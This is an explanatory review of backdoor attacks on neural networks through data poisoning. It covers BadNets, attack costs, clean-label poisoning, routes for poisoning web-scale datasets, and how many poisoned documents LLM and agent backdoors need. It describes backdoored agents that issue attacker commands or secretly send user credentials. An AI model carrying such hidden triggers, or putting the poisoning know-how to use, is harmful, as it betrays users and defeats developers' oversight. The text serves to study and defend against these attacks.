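# Trade-offs in planting neural network backdoors by poisoning: cost, lost accuracy and detectability

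## What a neural network backdoor is and how poisoning plants one

A backdoor, sometimes called a Trojan, is hidden behaviour that a neural network shows only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built one into a classifier of US traffic signs. The network recognised ordinary stop signs about as well as an honestly trained one did, so tests on ordinary photographs would have revealed little wrong. But it misclassified most stop signs with a small yellow square on them as speed-limit signs. The usual way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples so that the model learns something the attacker chose.

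A neural network is a calculation made of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The output is the neuron's activation, and a layer's activations form a vector. A classifier's last layer gives a probability for each label, and the most probable label is the network's answer.

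Training normally sets the weights. A loss function measures how far the network's answers on labelled examples are from the correct ones. The training program computes the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. This process, repeated many times, is called gradient descent. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on far less data. Gradient descent fits the network to whatever labels it is given, and a large network often has capacity left over after fitting the correct ones. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, attribute backdoors to this spare capacity, which lets a network associate a trigger with a label and still learn its proper task.

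### Terms and measures

A trigger may be a patch of pixels, a word, a pair of glasses or a faint distortion of a whole image. The target label is the output the attacker wants for inputs that contain the trigger. The poison rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned, so 500 poisoned images among 50,000 is a rate of 1%. In the simplest attacks, poisoned examples have wrong labels, such as "speed limit" on a picture of a stop sign, and a person looking through the data could notice the mistake. In clean-label poisoning, every poisoned example keeps a label that looks correct to a human.

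Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target label. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021) also excludes inputs from the target class, but Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define the rate over the whole test set. With ten equally common labels, a perfect classifier that ignored the trigger would score 10% over the whole test set and zero with the exclusion. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) computes clean accuracy and attack success for the backdoored model and a matching clean model, on the same triggered inputs, and takes the differences as the backdoor's effect.

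The false trigger rate is the share of untriggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target label. It has no settled name, and the closest published measurements differ slightly from this definition. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) used real objects as triggers, meant to work only on inputs from one chosen class. With a fake beard as the trigger, one attack reached a success rate of 98.7% at a clean accuracy of 99.9%. But objects that merely resembled the trigger activated the backdoor in 50.8% of cases, and the real trigger also worked on 12.5% of inputs from classes that the attacker had not meant to affect. Neither the success rate nor the clean accuracy measures these accidental activations, which might lead a user to discover the backdoor.

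### How training on poisoned data produces the backdoor

In outline, the attacker puts the trigger on some training examples, gives them the target label and mixes them with the rest. Ordinary training does what remains. Its loss then has a clean term and a poisoned term:

L(θ) = mean over clean examples of ℓ(f_θ(x), y) + λ · mean over poisoned examples of ℓ(f_θ(x′), t)

Here θ stands for all the network's weights, f_θ(x) for its output on input x, ℓ for the loss on one example, y for the correct label, x′ for an input with the trigger on it and t for the target label. The number λ sets how much the poisoned term counts. When somebody trains on the mixed data without reweighting it, λ is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples, which is p/(1 − p) at a poison rate p, or about 0.01 at a rate of 1% and 0.11 at 10%. An attacker who can only supply data raises λ by supplying more poison, while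 one who runs the training can set it directly. Li and colleagues give a more general form with a third term, for the chance that a person or a program recognises the poisoned examples. In their framework, *BadNets* is the case where that term has a weight of zero.

*Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (2024) describes the procedure as multitask learning with two conflicting objectives. How sharply they conflict depends a good deal on the trigger. If the trigger never occurs in clean data, no input appears with two different labels, and a network with enough capacity can in principle satisfy both objectives. If the trigger is common in clean data, the network must get some of those inputs wrong.

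Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, write the backdoored model in an idealised form:

y = g(x)h(x) + f(x)(1 − h(x))

The function f is the normal model, g gives the attacker's output, and h detects the trigger and returns a value between 0 and 1. On an ordinary input, h is 0 and the answer is f(x). On a triggered input, h is 1 and the answer is g(x), which is always the same if the attack has a single target label. If h misses triggers, the attack success rate falls. If h detects triggers in clean inputs, the false trigger rate rises and clean accuracy drops. Clean accuracy can drop even when h is perfect, because learning the extra task has made f worse.

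Gu and colleagues had described a similar design with two networks side by side, one for the task and one for the trigger, and a layer that merges their outputs. A user who has fixed the network's design would notice a second network, so the attacker needs weights that make the one permitted network do both jobs. Poisoning is one way to find them. Tang and colleagues note that a network trained on poisoned data learns g and h implicitly and need not have a separate part for either. They point to earlier work in which silencing the neurons tied to a backdoor badly damaged performance on the ordinary task, which suggests that the two functions share neurons. The formula describes how a backdoored network responds to inputs but is a poor guide to how its weights are arranged.

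### The experiments of 2017

*BadNets* is the usual starting point for this literature. Gu and colleagues began with MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and a convolutional network (one that slides small filters across an image) that was 99.5% accurate. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. They checked that this corner is always dark in ordinary images, so the trigger would not appear by accident. For the single pixel, they tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a different target digit. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some cases fell by 0.05. At most 0.09% of triggered images failed to receive the attacker's label.

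In a harder version, the trigger made the network read each digit as the next one up. Average clean error was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the network trained on clean data, and the attack failed on 0.56% of triggered images. Raising the proportion of poisoned images increased clean error and reduced the attack's failure rate, but poisoning 10% was enough for the attack to work. In some runs the researchers also had to change the step size or batch size to get training to converge, which only an attacker who runs the training can do.

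The traffic-sign experiment used 8,612 images of stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The trigger was a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. It was meant to make the network classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

| Network | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
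| Honest baseline | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues describe the average accuracies as comparable with the baseline, which is fair for the square and the flower. But accuracy on speed-limit signs, the attack's target class, fell by 3.6 to 12 points in all three networks. Some of this may be chance, since there was only one network for each trigger, but a user who looked only at the average would have missed it. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

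They then examined a related network, in which the trigger produced a random wrong label, and found three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was present. The backdoor partly survived when they retrained the network's final layers on Swedish signs, as a user who had downloaded it might. The retrained network's accuracy on clean Swedish signs was 74.9%, compared with 72.7% for one retrained from a network without a backdoor. On triggered signs, the figures were 61.6% and 70.2%. Amplifying the trigger neurons by a factor of 20 before retraining lowered the backdoored network's accuracy to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean ones.

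In the same year, Liu, Xie and Srivastava considered a company that buys a trained network from a dishonest vendor in *Neural Trojans* (2017). The network was meant to read handwritten digits, and the trigger was any digit 4 printed in a computer font, rather than a mark added to an image. They trained ten backdoored networks, one for each possible target label, each on 60,000 handwritten digits and 864 printed fours, a poison rate of about 1.4%. On average, 99.2% of held-out printed fours produced the target label. Clean accuracy averaged 97.77%, against 97.97% for a single honest network. With only one network for comparison, we can't tell whether the backdoor caused such a small gap. One of the ten target labels was 4, the correct label for a printed four, so an attack success rate that excludes inputs already belonging to the target class would leave out that network.

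### Who attacks, and what the defender can inspect

Attackers differ in what they can change. Some can only alter data, for instance by publishing a poisoned image collection that others download. Others control the training. A customer might send clean data and a network design to a dishonest cloud platform, which can then train on any data with any settings. A third group can change the finished model, because they publish it or can tamper with the file on its way to the user. Li and colleagues rank these three kinds of attacker by increasing power, so all three can carry out an attack that needs only poisoned data. This ranking does not always hold, since Tang and colleagues assume an attacker who can modify the finished model but does not see the training data, and who inserts the backdoor without retraining the network. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks*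 (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks more finely by point of entry, listing software libraries, individual neurons and hardware as well as data and models.

The more of the training process an attacker controls, the less a defender can inspect. Someone who trains a model on a downloaded dataset can examine the data, the resulting model and the inputs it receives in use. A customer who has a platform train the model can examine the model and those inputs, but cannot see which data the platform actually used. A user who downloads a trained model is in much the same position, while one who uses a model only through an online interface sees just the inputs and the answers. Detectors exist for data, for models and for inputs in use, but a defender can choose only among those that their access allows.

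Nearly every user can at least measure a network's accuracy on their own examples. In Gu and colleagues' threat model, the user accepts a network only if it reaches a required accuracy on a private validation set that the attacker has never seen. The user will therefore reject a network if the backdoor lowers its clean accuracy too far, without needing a specialised detector.

### Adversarial examples and ordinary poisoning

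An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that an honestly trained network misclassifies it. Gu and colleagues compare such inputs to bugs in non-malicious models. The attacker has to compute the alteration, usually from the network's gradients or from repeated queries, and uses whatever pattern results. A backdoor attacker picks the pattern in advance and has the network trained to respond to it. The two can look alike from outside, since a universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that fools a network on many different inputs. The difference is then whether someone trained the network to respond to the pattern.

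The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, states that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data. Li and colleagues write that the backdoor attacker has no additional requirements at inference, when the trained model is in use. These seemingly conflicting statements are compatible if one separates placing a trigger from computing one. The attacker must get the trigger into an input, for example by sticking a note on a sign, but does not need to query the model first to compute it.

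An attacker can also poison data simply to make a model worse. NIST calls this availability poisoning and notes that standard performance measures usually reveal it, because the damage affects all inputs. Gu and colleagues discuss an earlier attack on collaborative training in which 10% poisoned data made a network misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time. A validation set would have exposed this attack immediately. Targeted poisoning is less noticeable and changes the model's answer on a few inputs chosen beforehand. It uses no trigger, so the attacker cannot cause the same effect on new inputs at will.

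### The three costs

Planting a backdoor by poisoning takes work, lowers the model's accuracy and carries some risk of detection. The work is measured by the computation used in training and the number of poisoned examples needed. The lost accuracy is the difference in accuracy on clean inputs between the backdoored model and a model of the same design trained without poisoning. Defenders can detect the attack in the training data, in the finished model or in the inputs it receives in use. For detectors that score whole models, researchers often report the AUC, the probability that the detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The three-term loss of Li and colleagues accounts for errors on clean inputs and the visibility of the poisoned examples, but not for the attacker's work or the traces that a backdoor leaves in activations,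 neurons and weights.

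## The computing cost of training a backdoor in

An attacker who only poisons data doesn't have to train the model. The victim does that with the usual program and hardware, and the poison hardly changes the compute required. Altering existing examples keeps the dataset the same size, while adding new ones at a poison rate of 1% makes each pass through the data about 1% longer.

A dishonest training provider can plant a backdoor almost as cheaply. *A Survey on Neural Trojans* notes that users often outsource training because it takes so much hardware and time. The customer's fee then covers the training run, and the provider pays extra only for the added examples. Someone who publishes a backdoored model for others to download has no customer to charge and must pay for any training the backdoor needs. That attacker can train a network from scratch or fine-tune one that somebody else has already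 trained.

The US intelligence research agency IARPA faced the same choice when its TrojAI programme built collections of clean and backdoored models for testing detectors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the programme trained models from scratch whenever it could, because random starting weights produced a more varied set. For every round with large language models it fine-tuned existing ones, since even the smaller models needed too much computation to train from scratch. Fine-tuning saves computation, but a defender who has the original model can examine how the fine-tuned weights differ from it. Reese and colleagues report that this made detection significantly easier.

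### Estimating the operations

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common estimate of the arithmetic needed to train one is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A network's parameters are the weights and constants adjusted during training. Running one token through the network takes about 2 operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Computing the gradients takes about 4 more, 2 to carry the error signal back through the layers and 2 to work out how each parameter should change. Training therefore takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token. *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025) uses the same figure for training, and about 2 for generating a token with a finished model. This estimate doesn't apply to convolutional networks, which do far more arithmetic per parameter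 because they apply the same small filters at many positions in an image.

Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, fine-tuned backdoors into a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has about 494 million parameters. Their data came from AG News, a collection with 120,000 short training articles in four categories. At an assumed 60 tokens per article, one pass through the collection covers 7.2 million tokens and takes

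6 × 494,000,000 × 7,200,000 ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁶ operations.

A processor that sustained 10¹⁴ operations per second, also an assumed figure, would finish in under four minutes.

Pretraining, the first long stage of training on general text, takes far more computation. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, says it pretrained the Qwen2.5 family on up to 18 trillion tokens. By the same arithmetic, 18 trillion tokens would take about 5.3 × 10²² operations, as many as 2.5 million passes through AG News. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, cite an estimate that a model with 500 billion parameters makes the best use of its training computation with 11 trillion tokens, or 22 per parameter. At that ratio, the small Qwen model would need far less text, but pretraining it would still take as much computation as 1,500 passes.

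Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. If a layer's weights form a 1,000 by 1,000 table, full fine-tuning adjusts all million numbers. LoRA with a rank of 8 instead trains a 1,000 by 8 table and an 8 by 1,000 table, 16,000 numbers in all, and adds their product to the original weights. Training then needs gradients and running averages only for the two small tables, so it should use less memory. The saving in computation is much smaller, because each token still has to go forwards through the whole network and the error signal still has to come back. Roughly 4 of the 6 operations per parameter remain.

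| Training | 494 million parameters | 500 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, 22 tokens per parameter | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Full fine-tuning, one pass of 7.2 million tokens | 2.1 × 10¹⁶ | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| LoRA, the same pass | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |

These operation counts are calculated from the rule, not measured. They also apply to training on clean data, because a poisoned example takes as much computation to process as a clean one.

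### Measured times and memory

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, timed each stage of an attack on five trained networks. They assumed an attacker who can download a network but not its training data. The attack first computes a trigger that strongly activates a few chosen neurons inside the network. It then constructs artificial inputs for every output label to replace the missing training data. Finally, it retrains the network's later layers on these inputs, with and without the trigger. All the timings come from a laptop with no graphics processor.

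| Network's task | Trigger (minutes) | Substitute data (minutes) | Retraining (minutes) | Total (hours, arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 12.7 | 5,000 | 218 | 87.2 |
| Speech recognition | 2.9 | 400 | 21 | 7.1 |
| Age recognition | 2.5 | 350 | 61 | 6.9 |
| Attitude of a sentence | 0.5 | 100 | 4 | 1.7 |
| Driving in a simulator | 1 | 100 | 2 | 1.7 |

Retraining took under four hours in every case. Making the substitute data took between 85% and 97% of the total time. The face network was the slowest because it has 2,622 output labels, and each needed its own artificial inputs, which took about two minutes a label. Liu and colleagues claim that the attack can handle a very complex network within a day, but the face network's 5,000 minutes is about three and a half days, and their slides on the work give "several days". An attacker who has some of the real data can skip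 making substitute data. Tang and colleagues did this to save time when they reproduced the attack.

In the four classification networks, the trigger produced the target label in 90.8% to 100% of cases, and clean accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.5 percentage points. Retraining only the later layers saved time, and starting from a middle layer gave the best results. Starting near the input took much longer and gave poor results, because only a small part of the trigger could influence any one neuron there. Starting near the output was quick but left too few weights to adjust. A larger trigger also improved results, though it was easier to see. On the face network, a trigger covering 4% of the image worked 71.5% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by 22.8 percentage points, while one covering 10% always worked and caused no measurable loss.

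Tang and colleagues estimated in 2020 that planting one backdoor by poisoning, with either the *BadNets* attack or that of Liu and colleagues, takes about 10% of the original training time. The original training took several hours to several days, depending on the task and network. In their *BadNets* runs, the poisoned set was a fifth the size of the original training set, and retraining took 10 passes through the data for traffic signs and 20 for faces. They did not try either attack on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images, because retraining would have taken too long. Their own method attaches a small separate network to each target model in a few seconds. Training the small network took another 1,000 rounds, but an attacker can reuse it.

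The 10% figure is probably about right for the image classifiers of that period, which learned from many passes through one modest dataset. An attacker who retrained such a network on the same images plus a fifth as many poisoned ones repeated a fair part of the original work. The figure is a poor guide to language models. Their pretraining data is thousands or millions of times larger than a typical fine-tuning set, so the attacker's share of the total computation is correspondingly smaller.

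Wang and colleagues recorded peak memory use of 11.59 GiB for full fine-tuning of the small Qwen model on poisoned data and 13.43 GiB for LoRA. (A GiB is 2³⁰ bytes, slightly more than a gigabyte.) One would expect LoRA to use less memory, and the paper does not explain why it used more. A different batch size could produce this result, since the memory for activations grows with the number of examples processed at once. Either run would fit on a consumer graphics card with 16 GiB. The paper also tests direct edits to the weights but gives no comparable memory figure for them, and Wang and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that editing uses less computation overall.

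### Whether retraining is still expensive

Computing power is not a barrier to training a backdoor into a small network, and it hardly was in 2018, when four of five retraining runs on a laptop took about an hour or less. Wang and colleagues trained a clean ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with about 11 million parameters, using at most 1.76 GiB of memory. Poisoned examples would not change that figure much.

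Fine-tuning a language model of half a billion parameters also takes little computing, as the estimate above suggests. Reese and colleagues call fine-tuning "time-consuming and data-intensive" in comparison with methods that edit weights directly, which need orders of magnitude fewer examples. This can be true even when a fine-tuning run takes minutes.

For frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, the computing needed depends on which training the attacker has to do. By the table's figures, one fine-tuning pass on a model of 500 billion parameters takes about 60 hours on one processor running at 10¹⁴ operations per second. Memory is the greater obstacle. Ordinary full fine-tuning keeps about 16 bytes for each parameter (the weight, its gradient and two running averages, at 4 bytes each), or 8 terabytes in all, which would fill a hundred processors with 80 gigabytes each. With LoRA,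 the frozen weights can take 2 bytes each, so the total of 1 terabyte would fit on thirteen of these processors, before counting activations. Fine-tuning at this size is beyond a hobbyist's own equipment but within reach of someone who can rent a small cluster for a few days. The attacker also needs the model's weights, which many developers keep private.

Training such a model from scratch takes about 1.5 million times as many operations as the fine-tuning pass. Few besides large developers could pay for that. An attacker who wants a backdoor in a frontier model from the start has little reason to, because if they poison the pretraining data, the developer pays for the training. The attacker still has to prepare the poisoned examples and get them into the dataset.

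### Making clean-label poisons

Clean-label poisoning can require a good deal of computation to prepare the data. If an attacker adds a trigger to a picture of a dog and keeps the label "dog", the network can learn the label from the dog without relying much on the trigger. Many clean-label attacks therefore use gradient descent to change each picture's pixels slightly, so that training on the picture strengthens the link between trigger and label. The attacker needs a network to compute these gradients. Because the victim has not trained one yet, the attacker uses a surrogate, a network they hope will respond similarly to the victim's.

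The cost has two parts:

cost ≈ training the surrogate + poisoned examples × adjustment steps × one forward and backward run

Adjusting 500 poisoned images, with an assumed 250 steps for each, takes 125,000 runs through the network, as many as two and a half passes through a dataset of 50,000 images. Training the surrogate from scratch would normally take many more passes, so it accounts for most of the computation unless the attacker can download a suitable network. A method that keeps retraining the surrogate while it adjusts the images multiplies this larger part of the computation.

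Some clean-label attacks don't optimise each example individually. Reese and colleagues describe clean-label backdoors in networks that classify PDF files as harmless or malicious from 135 numerical features. The TrojAI team first trained a clean surrogate network, measured which features most influenced its answers, and built the trigger from those features. It also had to discard altered examples that no valid PDF could match. The data covered about 20,000 files and the networks had only two to seven layers, so training the surrogate would have taken very little compute. With a large image or language model as the surrogate, this step could take more compute than any other part of the attack.

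### Getting poisoned data into a web-scale dataset

Carlini and colleagues estimated what an attacker would pay to control part of a dataset collected from the web. Some large image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, so each user has to download the images. Whoever controls an address at the time of the download decides what the user receives. Many of the domains had expired and were for sale. The researchers calculated that an attacker could have taken control of 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60. LAION-400M has about 400 million images, so this would have bought about 40,000 of them at 0.15 cents each. A budget of $1,000 would have bought between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of ten datasets, and generally a larger share of the older ones.

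By comparison, Carlini and colleagues note that existing attacks on uncurated datasets often need only 0.01% of the data. But in the work behind that figure, the attacker could choose the captions as well as the images, whereas someone who buys a domain cannot change the captions. The price is also out of date, because six of the ten datasets adopted integrity checks after the researchers warned their maintainers. These checks use cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that show whether a file has changed since the maintainers indexed it.

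Text corpora present a different problem, because developers filter web pages heavily before training on them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated planting text in public comment sections on stored copies of web pages to estimate how often it would survive. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of the sampled pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments passed the later filters for form, language and quality. Multiplying the three rates suggests that planted text would reach the training data from about 0.13% of the sampled pages.

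At that rate, placing 250 poisoned documents, a number that Graf and colleagues take from earlier work on backdoors, would mean attempts on about 190,000 pages, within a range they give of 100,000 to a million. Most attempts would fail at once because the page has no comment section, so only around 6,500 comments would be posted. The estimate is based on the attacker being able to post in every comment section, so moderators and login requirements would increase the effort required. When a developer has another model rewrite the pages before training, as some now do, about two-thirds of planted false claims keep their meaning, but the rewriting removes the signal from less natural strings. Advertisements do not work as a route because their content does not appear in the text that crawlers extract.

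Filtering is inexpensive for the developer. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports filtering 252.6 billion web documents with simple rules, which kept about 15% of them and cost roughly $11,300 in computing.

In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. People have since begun to try, though mostly to damage AI models in general. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines online discussions of these efforts and the tools mentioned in them, including a public service that supplies poisoned text for crawlers to collect. In 11 threads, participants claim that this text gets past the filters on pretraining data, while in 16 they expect the filters to remove it.

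## How much poisoned data a backdoor needs

An attacker chooses how many examples to poison and how conspicuous to make the trigger. Poisoning fewer examples takes less work and leaves less for an inspector to find, but it gives the network less evidence that the trigger predicts the target label. A stronger trigger, such as a larger or brighter patch, can make up for this but is easier to see.

Researchers have usually stated the amount of poison as a poison rate, the fraction of training examples that are poisoned. An attack that needs a fixed rate gets harder as the training set grows, because the attacker has to supply more poisoned examples. If the attack instead needs a fixed number of poisoned examples, k, a larger training set doesn't make it harder, and its poison rate in a dataset of n examples, k/n, halves each time the dataset doubles.

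### A fixed number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested these two possibilities in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is close to the most efficient ratio. To vary the amount of data without changing the model, they also trained the two smaller models on half as much text and on twice as much. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data for each of these eight set-ups and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

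The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output, which is higher when text is harder to predict, with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The backdoor also appeared after models had read a similar number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text lay between them. The perplexity rises are averages over 300 prompts, so they do not show how often the trigger worked.

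The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table compares that fixed amount with a fixed poison rate of 0.1%, which earlier work on pretraining assumed. The document counts and the last row are calculated, and nobody has tested a model of the size in the last row.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison rate with 250 documents | Documents needed for a rate of 0.1% |
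|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |
| 500 billion | 10 trillion | 0.000004% | 6 million |

Souly and colleagues suggest that two effects of model size roughly cancel out. Larger models are trained on more clean text, which dilutes the poison, but they also need fewer examples to learn. A rare trigger probably also helps. Clean documents almost never contain it, so training on them does little to weaken its link to the gibberish.

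A second set of experiments used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints (copies saved during training). The researchers resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on. But the model needed more of them when they were packed densely into the same batches, the groups of examples processed in one training step. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data. When they filled whole batches with poison, the attack took about four batches to succeed, or some 4,100 examples at Pythia's batch size of 1,024. The "near-constant" number of poisoned examples therefore depends on the attack and the training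 setup.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned ones it needed. The researchers fitted a curve to these runs:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^k)

Here n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples. By this curve, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. The required number grows roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas would fit the same range, so the curve is unreliable for much larger datasets.

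They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo through its public interface. The language-switching backdoor needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is a poison rate of 5% to 9% in the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% in the largest. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, affected the required number much more than the amount of clean data did. On 1,000 examples, cutting the learning rate sixteenfold raised the required number from 20 to 90. An attacker who only supplies data may not know the learning rate.

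Later training can undo a backdoor. The German backdoor in Pythia faded slowly as the model read more clean text. It faded much faster when the researchers imitated safety training by teaching the model to answer German questions in English. The attack's success rate then fell almost to zero in Pythia, and 100 such examples brought it below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo. This training targeted the behaviour the attacker wanted, so it probably worked better than real safety training would, because the designers of real safety training do not know what to correct. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives a realistic training process.

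### More complex behaviour

Producing gibberish is about the simplest thing a backdoor can do, and Souly and colleagues left open whether harder behaviours need more poisoned data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same point and adds that the largest model Souly and colleagues tested was much smaller than frontier models. It argues that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to leak data.

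Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a harder behaviour, in which an agent that operates a computer by typing commands issues a command chosen by the attacker. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to train the models as agents. In the runs below, the trigger was a string that does not occur in ordinary text. The figures give the share of triggered prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command.

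| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 0% | – |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | – | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

The attack also failed with 250 documents in three further runs, one at each model size, that used a different trigger. These documents were shorter than those in the gibberish experiments, which weakens this evidence against the figure of 250. The poison rates that Hu and colleagues report imply about 200 tokens per document, so 250 documents held about 50,000 tokens, an eighth as much text as in the gibberish experiments. But 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than in those experiments, and the command still appeared on at most 1.4% of prompts. On a single attempt, the rate in the 4-billion-parameter model was 0.07%.

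With 50,000 poisoned documents, success ranged from 0.6% to 20.8% across the three model sizes. It should have been about equal if the number of poisoned documents required were constant for this behaviour. But each figure comes from a single run, and results varied a good deal by chance. At a poison rate of 0.1%, three runs of the largest model that differed only in random seed gave success rates between 3.8% and 20.0%. The experiment therefore neither confirms nor refutes a constant number for complex behaviour, though it does show that the number can be far above 250.

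The content of the poison can matter more than its amount. With a trigger that occurs naturally in some users' requests, the largest model reached an average of 92.7% at a poison rate of 0.1%. With the same trigger and rate, a different style of poisoned document gave only 3.2%.

Poisoning through the web takes much more work if a backdoor needs more poisoned documents. If 0.13% of attempts reach the training data, as Graf and colleagues estimate for comment sections, an attacker would have to try about 1.9 million pages to place 2,500 documents and about 38 million to place 50,000.

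In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied a comparable behaviour in fine-tuning. Their agent carried out the user's request correctly but also sent the user's credentials to the attacker when the trigger was present. In 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as planted if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests.

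No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up nearly half the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples, but showed no steady trend with the poison rate. These results support Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold here, compared with a hundredfold in their fine-tuning experiments. The number needed was at least eight times the 50 to 90 examples that had been enough to make GPT-3.5-turbo switch language. The two studies differed in behaviour, model and training settings, so the gap cannot be attributed to complexity alone.

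Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. Four runs on the same data ended with almost the same training loss, yet their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. An attacker who cannot train the model would need to supply a good deal more than the minimum to be confident of success.

The useful share of poisoned data also had an upper limit. Among the successful runs, 31 of 36 models had a false trigger rate of 2% or less when poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did.

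### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean examples while keeping the poisoned ones fixed could make the backdoor stronger, even though it diluted the poisoned data.

Their simplest case is a small classifier of MNIST digits. The poison was 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner, all labelled 7. The training set also held correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. After training, the network called 9.8% of test images of those four digits a 7 when the patch was added. The researchers then added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set, which sharply cut the share of poisoned images. The network now called 60.5% of the patched test images a 7, but almost never did so for test digits without the patch.

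Before the clean images were added, every 0 to 4 in the training data had both the patch and the label 7, so the network could predict the label from the digit's shape alone. The added images showed the same shapes with other labels, which made the patch a better predictor of the label 7. Testing the backdoor on 5, 6, 8 and 9 is demanding because none of those digits had the patch in training. The attack success rate on patched images of 0 to 4 might well have been high even before the clean images were added.

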